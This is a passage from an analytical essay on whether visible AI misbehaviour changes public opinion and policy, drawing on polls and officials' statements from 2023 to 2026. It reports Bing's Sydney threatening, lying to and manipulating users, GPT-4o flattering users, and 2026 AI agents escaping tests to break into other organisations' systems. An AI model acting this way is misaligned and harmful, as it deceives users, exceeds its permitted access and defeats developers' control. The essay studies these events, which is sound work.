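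*AI #1*, a newsletter's roundup from that month, collects many of the examples. When one user asked where he could see the new *Avatar* film, Sydney insisted that the year was still 2022, suggested that his phone had a virus and told him, "You have not been a good user." It called another user who had published its rules a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". It told the Times columnist that it loved him and that he was unhappily married. It compared an Associated Press reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence linking the reporter to a murder in the 1990s. The philosopher Seth Lazar filmed it threatening him and then deleting the threat.

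Some of these users had provoked Sydney, though the person who wanted to see *Avatar* had only asked for film times. The columnist had asked it to imagine its hidden "shadow self" and what that self might want to do, so a dark answer was a fairly good response. As *AI #1* argues, nobody should take a language model's account of its feelings too seriously when the user has asked for one.

Microsoft had tested an earlier version of its Bing chatbot in public without attracting much attention. Willison found a forum post from 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT's release, in which a user in India complained that "Sidney" was misbehaving. By February 2023, millions of people had used ChatGPT and large companies were competing over chatbots, so similar behaviour made headlines. Public misbehaviour therefore wasn't enough to cause alarm until people were already interested in chatbots, and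 according to the wake-up claim, that interest came largely from ChatGPT.

Microsoft responded by limiting users to five messages per conversation and fifty a day, and restricting how much Sydney could talk about itself. Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who credits RLHF with making chatbots fit for the public, told the Associated Press that he was glad Microsoft was listening, but he called it disingenuous to suggest that the failures were only a matter of tone.

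People outside Microsoft could only guess why Sydney behaved so differently from ChatGPT. *AI #1* quotes Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, who suspected that Microsoft had taken a new model from OpenAI and trained it hurriedly on sample conversations, without RLHF. He reasoned that the roughly two and a half months since ChatGPT's launch were too short for Microsoft to reproduce OpenAI's process and fit the result into a search engine. 80,000 Hours' *What Bing's chatbot can tell us about AI risk* mentions this theory but also suggests that Microsoft might have used RLHF with too little data, poor data or a worse algorithm.

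The lesson from Sydney depends on how Microsoft trained it. If Gwern was right, Sydney showed what a powerful model may do when a company skips most of the training, and one could reasonably expect proper training to fix the problem. The episode would be more worrying if Microsoft had used full RLHF, because the usual method would have failed.

### A warning or a joke

*AI #1* reports that Sydney scared "a bunch of people who had not previously freaked out" about AI, and that the investor Paul Graham found the transcripts alarming. In online discussions, some people who already worried about AI risk hoped Sydney would be a warning shot, a failure frightening enough to make the world act before anything worse happened. One of them had seen Sydney at the top of several newspapers and thought the public might now be more open to the idea that AI was dangerous.

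Others enjoyed it. The Verge, a technology site, wrote in a headline that the chatbot was an emotionally manipulative liar and that people loved it. Sydney told one user that it was ranked 23rd on a leaderboard of Bing chatbots and was working towards a "Legendary" badge, all of which it had made up. Many users found its outbursts rather sweet, like a small child's tantrum. When Microsoft imposed its limits, many complained that the chatbot had become less fun and less useful, and some campaigned for Sydney's return.

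Microsoft's quick response could also have reassured people. One participant in those discussions predicted that some would dismiss later warnings by saying that Microsoft had already shut the system down. Another objected to the idea of a warning shot, arguing that by definition nothing terrible happens in one, so a sceptic can always call it a minor bug that engineers have fixed.

By the summer of 2023, American concern about AI had jumped, and Dutch opinion of ChatGPT had fallen and then recovered. But GPT-4 and the scientists' warnings also came out that spring, so it's unclear from the polls how much Sydney contributed to these changes. In April, YouGov found that 18% of Americans were very concerned about AI ending the human race, while 10% thought it impossible. AI ranked fifth in concern among the poll's nine possible causes of extinction.

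### Using a scare to teach people

*AI scares and changing public beliefs*, a post on a forum about AI risk, welcomes the prospect of more episodes like Sydney. It argues that reckless releases frighten people, which gives researchers worried about AI a chance to explain the larger danger while the public is listening. It gives two examples of sceptics who seemed to have changed their minds. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, still doubted that language models were really intelligent but had become more concerned about their dangers. Russ Roberts, who hosts the podcast EconTalk, had been highly sceptical of AI risk but seemed largely convinced after a conversation with the neuroscientist Erik Hoel.

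Two examples are weak evidence, and the post is, by its own account, not based on a systematic review. Marcus was worried mainly because OpenAI and Microsoft had released their products so quickly and had pushed Google to hurry too. He was judging the companies' conduct, and Sydney's hostility supported his case chiefly as a sign of haste. Roberts changed his mind while listening to someone explain the risks gently and at length, so the explanation may have influenced him more than the scare did.

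The post mainly warns that campaigners may waste such opportunities by being arrogant. It also warns that AI risk could become as polarised as climate change, a division it attributes to people's wish to share the beliefs of their social group. It recommends showing respect, letting people think things over and not claiming too much certainty. Someone who announces that humanity is 99% certain to die may have a chain of assumptions in mind, but a busy listener will probably decide that the speaker is crazy and move on.

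Specialists may be harder to persuade than the public. The post describes a conversation with a friend in machine learning who thought powerful AI was about 30 years away, if it ever came. So he saw little point in worrying about it yet, and expected solutions to become clearer nearer the time. A scare might shorten his estimate if it revealed an ability he hadn't expected, but a chatbot that merely insulted people would give him no reason to change it.

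80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to reduce risks from AI, considered Sydney a poor example of the danger. Its writer, who disclosed that his brother used to work for OpenAI, was worried about AI systems that might take power from humans to achieve their goals. He thought Sydney probably had no goals in this sense. In his view, it threatened people because its training had gone wrong, making it more like a video game released full of bugs than an AI trying to escape. He also thought it could do little harm, because the dangerous information it might reveal was easy to find online.

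He did draw one lesson from Sydney, that companies might release AI systems too early to win a race. But he thought Microsoft's haste with a chatbot didn't show how it would handle something truly dangerous, because companies have more reason to be careful with a product that could kill people than with one that could embarrass them. He worried more that a company might build a dangerous system without realising it.

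If 80,000 Hours is right, using Sydney to teach people about misaligned AI could backfire. People who learn that misaligned AI sounds angry may worry less when the next chatbot sounds pleasant, although a capable system with bad aims would have good reason to be polite. The episode might still help people who have never thought about AI risk, because it shows that a large company can release an AI that does things the company clearly didn't want. Alexander had hoped people would learn something similar from ChatGPT's lapses.

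### Flattery, abuse and lawsuits in 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it flattered users too much. In July, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler on the social network X. Parents also sued chatbot companies that year, alleging that conversations with chatbots had contributed to their children's suicides.

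Of these cases, Grok most resembles the rude but capable chatbot in the reassurance claim's comparison. GPT-4o was instead too agreeable, and a user who believed its compliments might have noticed nothing wrong. The lawsuits are harder to classify because a chatbot that encourages a desperate person may be warm and attentive throughout, so the harm becomes visible only when someone else reads the conversation.

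Several pollsters each repeated a question about AI while these cases were in the news. YouGov asked about extinction. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports Quinnipiac University's results on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and Gallup (2026) asked a similar question about AI in general. Pew Research Center (2026) has the latest results for the long-running question on concern and excitement.

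| Answer | Earlier poll | Later poll |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end the human race (YouGov) | 37% (March 2025) | 43% (June 2025) |
| AI will do more harm than good in my daily life (Quinnipiac) | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good, ages 18–29 (Gallup) | 36% (2025) | 47% (2026) |
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |

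The rise YouGov measured came before Grok praised Hitler, so that incident can't have caused it. The timing fits GPT-4o's flattery of users, but flattery is an unlikely reason to fear human extinction. The share of people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their own industry fell that spring, so people weren't becoming more pessimistic about everything. People also didn't need visible scandals to be worried. In late 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all adults, according to MarketingProfs.

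The Quinnipiac increase fits the timing of the consumer cases better, and the question is about everyday life, where such cases happen. But growing majorities in the same poll feared for jobs and education, and companies were spending enormous sums on AI. The poll can't show which of these made people more negative.

Gallup found the largest rise among adults under 30. The share who saw more harm than good fell slightly after ChatGPT's first year, from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose by 20 points in two years. Young adults use chatbots more and would be more likely to see bad behaviour themselves, but worry about jobs could also explain the rise. Gallup also reported a decline in Americans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. That trust is closer to perceived control than views on harm are, though a business can use an obedient AI irresponsibly.

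Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. This is the best sign that one of these cases caught people's attention. The people searching were presumably thinking about protection from an existing product, and may not have become more worried about losing control of AI.

### Agents that broke into other organisations' systems

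The incidents of 2026 were more serious because the AI systems did damage outside a conversation. That summer, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. At first neither company knew what was happening, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Willison called it "science fiction that happened" in the title of a blog post on 22 July. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during security tests that had been set up badly.

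These agents resembled the AI in warnings about loss of control much more than Sydney had. They acted against their developers' wishes and affected people who had never agreed to use them. But ordinary people learned of this only from company reports and the news, while the chatbots on their own phones stayed as polite as before.

The most useful before-and-after comparison comes from Reuters/Ipsos, which began asking Americans about AI's effect on society in March 2026. The share who called it negative rose from 36% in August to 39% in a poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, the highest figure so far. Only 11% called it positive. If the August sample was about the same size, chance alone could easily produce a difference of nearly four points, so the three-point rise may not be real.

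Even if the change between the August and September polls was real, the Hugging Face intrusion is not the obvious cause, because the news came out in July, before the August poll. Between August and the end of the September poll, leaders of several AI companies called for slower development, and a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned because he feared AI could wipe out humanity. Another Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, put the chance of this happening within ten years at more than 10%. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of respondents said they had followed the news about companies calling for a slowdown. These warnings may have been partly a response to the incidents, in which case misbehaviour would have affected the public indirectly, by frightening people in the industry first.

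British opinion seems to have followed a similar course. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* linked its September poll to a series of warnings that week. American and British polls cannot show how Australians reacted to another incident that year, which involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

Other September polls found widespread worry, but had no earlier results for comparison. Politico surveyed 2,064 Americans between 13 and 15 September, just after the industry leaders' calls. The Russian news agency Interfax reported in *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* that 17% were almost certain AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a serious risk, 26% saw a moderate one and 7% saw none. In the same poll, 48% wanted to pause further development and 31% wanted it to continue. In early October, Bull (2026)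 reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans in an AP-NORC poll thought AI was developing too fast.

These numbers are far higher than the 27% of voters who called extinction from AI likely in The Argument's poll before the incidents, but that doesn't necessarily mean anyone changed their mind. A person who sees a "moderate risk" of something usually doesn't think it likely.

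CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) came closer to measuring perceived control. Its September poll followed a summer of news about AI agents acting against their developers' wishes. Most Americans in the poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but even more worried that people would misuse them. Very few wanted to stop AI development completely.

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. They may think the companies can't control AI, or that the companies aren't trying hard enough. Repeating the Sentience Institute's 2023 question about whether people trust an AI's creators to keep control of it would better show whether the incidents had changed people's views.

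Seth Herd predicted that human-like but incompetent agents might change attitudes within weeks. The Reuters/Ipsos figures show no change that sudden between August and September. Opinion may have shifted before August, and YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) describes a faster change. The Existential Risk Observatory also cited the summer's incidents as one reason more Americans named AI, unprompted, as a possible cause of extinction.

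### The same incidents, different reactions

American liberals have become more worried that AI will end humanity, while conservatives' level of concern has hardly changed. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%.

Both groups had lived through the same three years of chatbot scandals and agent incidents. If misbehaviour alarmed people directly, conservatives should have become more worried too, unless something else was reassuring them. Politics is one plausible explanation. President Trump said in September that he saw no threat in AI, while Democrats called for stricter control of its development, and people often take their views on unfamiliar subjects from politicians they trust. *AI scares and changing public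 beliefs* had warned of this kind of division, but predicted that campaigners' mistakes would cause it.

The gap between the parties depends on the question. In Politico's poll, 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, a gap of nine points. When YouGov asked later that month how serious the risks of AI were, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called them very serious. Most Republicans apparently accept that the danger exists, but they are much less likely than Democrats to consider it very serious.

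## Whether reassuring chatbots explain the policy retreat after 2023

In 2025 the US government scrapped its main rules on advanced AI, and the British government put off the law it had promised. By then, officials and voters had used polite chatbots for more than two years, and none of the catastrophes that scientists had warned about in 2023 had happened. If the reassurance claim is right, people who get used to harmless assistants should see less need for rules, and a retreat like this should follow. But a change of president or a fear of falling behind China could also have caused it.

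Officials' stated reasons help distinguish these explanations, although politicians don't always give their real ones. A minister who opposes regulation because she wants economic growth, or because she distrusts the companies asking for it, may still think AI is dangerous. The reassurance claim would be better supported if officials said that the predicted disasters had not happened, that voluntary testing was working or that AI systems were safe.

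### The repeal of Biden's order

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, which had made companies report the results of safety tests on the most powerful models. Government Technology reported that people had expected this before he took office. On 23 January he signed a replacement, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). It required officials to review all agency actions taken under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. That policy was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security.

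Trump's order described existing policies as barriers to innovation and called for AI free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It contains no argument about whether AI is dangerous, and it uses the word "safe" only when citing the title of Biden's order. The accompanying White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America’s AI Leadership* (2025), called Biden's requirements "unnecessarily burdensome" and a threat to American technological leadership. An official might call safety rules unnecessary because he thinks the systems are safe, expects companies to run the tests anyway, or thinks the rules cost too much. The fact sheet doesn't give enough detail to tell which reason applied.

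The timing also suggests that politics mattered more than familiarity with chatbots. Biden kept his order in force until he left office, although his officials had been able to use the same chatbots for as long as Trump's officials had.

### Vance's speech in Paris

Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance spoke at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley summit. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he told the audience he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said people at such conferences were often too averse to risk, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He argued that countries would win the future by building power plants and chip factories, not by "hand-wringing about safety".

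The Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive’ AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025) presented the speech as an attack on European policy, and Vance did complain at length about what the EU's privacy and online content rules cost small firms. He was also suspicious of large firms, saying that the people who demanded regulation most aggressively were often those who already had an advantage in the market. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company.

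Governments were alarmed about AI in 2023 partly because industry leaders had warned them about it. Several chief executives had signed the extinction statement, and Sam Altman had suggested to senators that the government might license powerful models. An official who shares Vance's suspicion sees those warnings as an attempt to shut out competitors, and can dismiss them without having any opinion about whether chatbots are under control.

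Vance did mention AI systems that had visibly gone wrong, citing image generators that had shown George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He called this ridiculous, blamed governments, businesses and nonprofits for promoting "social agendas" through AI, and promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias. In his account, people had steered the systems too much, which is almost the opposite of losing control of them. A critic of RLHF might have used the same pictures to argue that developers can't reliably get the behaviour they want.

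Britain also disappointed supporters of international rules in Paris by declining to sign the summit's declaration on open, inclusive and ethical AI. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reported that Britain objected to the drafting, saying the text lacked "practical clarity". Computing suspected that the government, like the Americans, wanted growth from innovation without regulation.

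### Two safety institutes with new names

On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In 2023, Kyle had accused Sunak of moving too slowly. The institute would set up a team to study criminal misuse of AI and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle said the changes would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy".

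There is little sign in the details of a retreat from worrying about catastrophe, although the new name looks like one. Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, who remained its chair, said that it had focused on security from the start. Chemical and biological weapons were at the top of its list of risks.

Ten days later, Kyle explained the change in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. Kyle (2025) wrote that the AI capabilities most important to national security had shown a "clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months. Citing the International AI Safety Report, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, he also wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said the government did not yet know the full extent of these risks but must not ignore them.

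This letter is strong evidence that polite chatbots had not persuaded Kyle that AI was under control. Yet his government still had not passed a law, so a government can evidently take catastrophic risk seriously and still delay legislation. British officials had begun drafting a law under Sunak, about six months after the Bletchley summit, according to sources cited in GZERO Media's *The UK is plotting to regulate AI*. Labour then won the 2024 election after promising to regulate the development of the most advanced AI, but Ritchie and colleagues noted that it had not done so by July 2025.

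Kyle's press release also said the institute would "boost public confidence in AI" so that more people and businesses would use it. If polite assistants had already made the public confident, the government would have had less reason to spend money on building that confidence.

In June 2025, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the U.S. AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a Commerce Department statement, he complained that people had used national security to justify "censorship and regulations" for too long. The centre would keep testing AI, but with a focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

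The word "demonstrable" may matter more to the reassurance claim than the rest of Lutnick's statement. An official who acts only on demonstrable risks will do little about loss of control while AI systems behave well, whether or not he believes they always will.

### Predictions that seemed to have failed

David Sacks, an investor and Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, came closer to saying that events had disproved the fears. "Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote on X in August 2025, using a dismissive name for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduces his argument. He argued that doomers had predicted the leading model would rapidly improve itself, leave its rivals behind and become a godlike superintelligence, but that the best models performed about equally well, companies kept overtaking one another, and models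 were becoming more specialised.

Sacks acknowledged that AI was improving strongly, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the situation "could change". His evidence was about competition among companies and would have been equally strong if chatbots had behaved badly, so his post doesn't support the idea that their good behavior had reassured him. That evidence also counts against only one route to catastrophe, since five evenly matched companies could each build a system that nobody can control.

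Another White House official, Sriram Krishnan, went further and called the idea that AGI might arrive soon "disproven". One critic compared this reasoning to hearing a warning about COVID in November 2019 and calling it a false alarm in February 2020 because nobody you know has caught it.

How far a quiet period should reassure anyone depends on when the warnings said the danger would come. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer in 2023 is 50% confident that the warnings are right, and that no disaster will happen if they are wrong. If the warnings imply an 80% chance of disaster by August 2025, then a quiet two years should cut her confidence to

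(0.50 × 0.20) / (0.50 × 0.20 + 0.50 × 1) = 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 17%.

If they imply only a 2% chance by then, her confidence should hardly move:

(0.50 × 0.98) / (0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 1) = 0.49 / 0.99 ≈ 49%.

Geoffrey Hinton spoke in 2023 of a period of 5 to 20 years, so his warning was much closer to the second kind. He would have expected two years to pass without a disaster.

In 2023, one person worried about AI risk warned in an online discussion that efforts to alert the public may have been "too successful too soon". The writer thought that AI capable of causing extinction was probably more than ten years away. The writer predicted that by 2028 people would have seen many benefits from AI and some everyday harms, but nothing close to extinction, and the alarm of 2023 would "look a bit silly". Politicians who had spoken up would be embarrassed and harder to persuade again, just as the danger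 was becoming acute. The writer therefore advised campaigners to admit that nobody knew when dangerous AI would arrive, to cooperate with people concerned about AI's present harms, and not to gloat over winning a debate they might soon lose again.

Others doubted that the public would lose interest. One replied that AI would still be impressive enough in 2033 that few people would accuse anyone of crying wolf, and the writer agreed that this was a strong counterargument. Another expected new harms to keep people uneasy and mentioned a chatbot that had apparently contributed to a suicide.

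A more pessimistic commenter predicted that RLHF would keep language models "from going rogue" and that people would benefit from them, so AI would seem fine to anyone who wasn't thinking hard about the risk. The commenter expected politicians, pundits and celebrities in particular to react this way, because of their short attention spans.

Sacks's post came only two years later, well before 2028, and fits the warning about crying wolf. The forecast that AI would seem fine to most people was less accurate. American concern about AI had barely fallen by June 2025, and the suicides behind that year's lawsuits are the kind of harm the more optimistic commenter had in mind.

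### Sunak's confidence in voluntary testing

In 2023, Rishi Sunak said he wanted Britain to be the home of AI safety regulation. By November 2025 he was out of office and thought that "the right thing to do here is not to regulate", because companies such as OpenAI were "working really well" with the researchers in London who tested their models for potential harms. He said this at a Bloomberg conference to the columnist Parmy Olson, who reported it in *ChatGPT Has Been Handed the Right to Self-Rule* (Olson, 2025). The companies' cooperation was voluntary, and when Olson suggested that they might change their minds, Sunak replied that they hadn't reached that point so far.

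City AM's *Rishi Sunak* reported that Sunak had already opposed a "rush to regulate" before the Bletchley summit, so what Olson called a U-turn was mostly a change in his reason. He first cited the government's poor understanding of AI, and later the success of voluntary testing.

Of these officials and former officials, Sunak came closest to the reasoning in the reassurance claim, because he treated good conduct so far as a reason not to intervene, but he meant the conduct of companies, not chatbots. He also valued expert testing, which would be pointless if a chatbot's good behavior proved it was safe. His argument has a weakness similar to Holden Karnofsky's King Lear problem, since a company that cooperates with testing when it has little to lose may stop when a bad result would delay a valuable product.

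*Soft-pedalling AI regulation is like playing with fire* (Olson, 2025), another printing of the column, gives a broader explanation for why governments had relaxed. They wanted to use AI to revive stagnant economies, and they felt strict rules weren't needed "without clear evidence of widespread harm". The second motive resembles Michael Nielsen's argument that officials can neglect a danger without holding any false belief about it. Training chatbots to be polite contributes to this neglect by removing many of the harms that would otherwise serve as evidence. Olson's explanation is one columnist's interpretation, but it fits Lutnick's focus on demonstrable risks.

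### Which reasons support the reassurance claim

| Reason for having fewer rules | Who gave it | Would it support the reassurance claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Staying ahead of other countries | Trump, Vance | No |
| Innovation and economic growth | Trump, Vance, Kyle | No |
| Distrust of large companies that ask for rules | Vance | No |
| Opposition to censorship or political bias | Trump, Vance, Lutnick | No |
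| Predicted disasters did not come | Sacks | Partly, but he cited competition between companies |
| Voluntary testing works | Sunak, after leaving office | Partly, but he cited the companies' cooperation |
| AI is safe because it behaves well | None of them | Yes |

Officials may have believed that AI was under control without saying so. Someone who finds a chatbot helpful every day might give less weight to a warning without noticing why, and then explain a decision against regulation in terms of growth or China. Public statements can't rule this out. But the belief would have given officials a simple and attractive argument against regulation, so it is surprising that none of them used it.

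American worry about AI stayed high throughout the retreat, which also counts against the claim that chatbots reassured the public. Sacks acknowledged the public's dislike of AI in November 2025, when he blamed it on a billion-dollar campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025).

Few voters made AI a priority, so officials could disappoint a worried public at little political risk. The retreat could therefore have happened even if no one had become less afraid of AI.

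### Policy after the incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke into other companies' systems, which provided a rough test of this explanation. If officials had relaxed because AI seemed harmless, clear evidence that it could do harm on its own should have made them reconsider.

Sacks did not soften his opposition to more AI safety measures. Fortune (2026) reported that in January 2026, while still in office, he equated arguing for such measures with deliberately giving up the race for AI. By August he had left the job and was accusing Dario Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans get their driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, responded that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

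In September, Amodei wrote publicly about the danger of losing control of AI and called on companies to pace the development of new models. Altman and Elon Musk supported him, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. Some Democratic and Republican lawmakers were alarmed by researchers' warnings that month and called for more action. Trump blamed the concerns on "negative forces" and repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

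Even so, on 29 September Trump announced the White House Accord, an agreement with the heads of leading AI companies. It is voluntary, like the commitments Biden obtained in 2023. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intend, which is a large part of what alignment means. They also said they would try to ensure that their AI tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

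That last promise, made in 2026, describes what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had done a few months earlier. The match in wording is the best evidence that the incidents influenced the accord, since Trump did not present it as a response to them. The equivalent promise companies made in 2023 was to test whether future models could copy themselves, which was still a hypothetical danger to most people.

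Five days later, Trump, who now calls AI "Super Intelligence", created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and keep the United States in the lead. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to run it. The group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. It will also review how the government finds out about breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

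Clayton's reasons for avoiding strict rules were much the same as those given in 2025. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the Wall Street Journal. In a television interview on 30 September, reported in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he had rejected a pause, arguing that other countries would carry on without the United States. He thought existing laws on consumer protection and product liability could deal with harm from AI. He compared AI to early aviation, when the country had promoted flying and safety at the same time.

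The incidents therefore seem to have changed what American officials would discuss more than what they would require. This counts against the claim that reassuring chatbots explain the retreat. Trump's administration still objected to regulation after AI had visibly misbehaved, so its objections probably never depended on believing that AI was harmless. However, the evidence covers only a few months, and governments often take longer to change course. Clayton's report is due around the beginning of February 2027.

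These events support the wake-up claim only indirectly. In 2023 an Australian minister's officials and an American senator both cited ChatGPT or its sudden fame as a reason to pay attention. In 2026 the accord dealt with hacking and auditing, the lawmakers were responding to warnings from people in the industry, and Clayton talked about national security. Chatbots had made AI familiar, but officials no longer needed them to see what AI could do.
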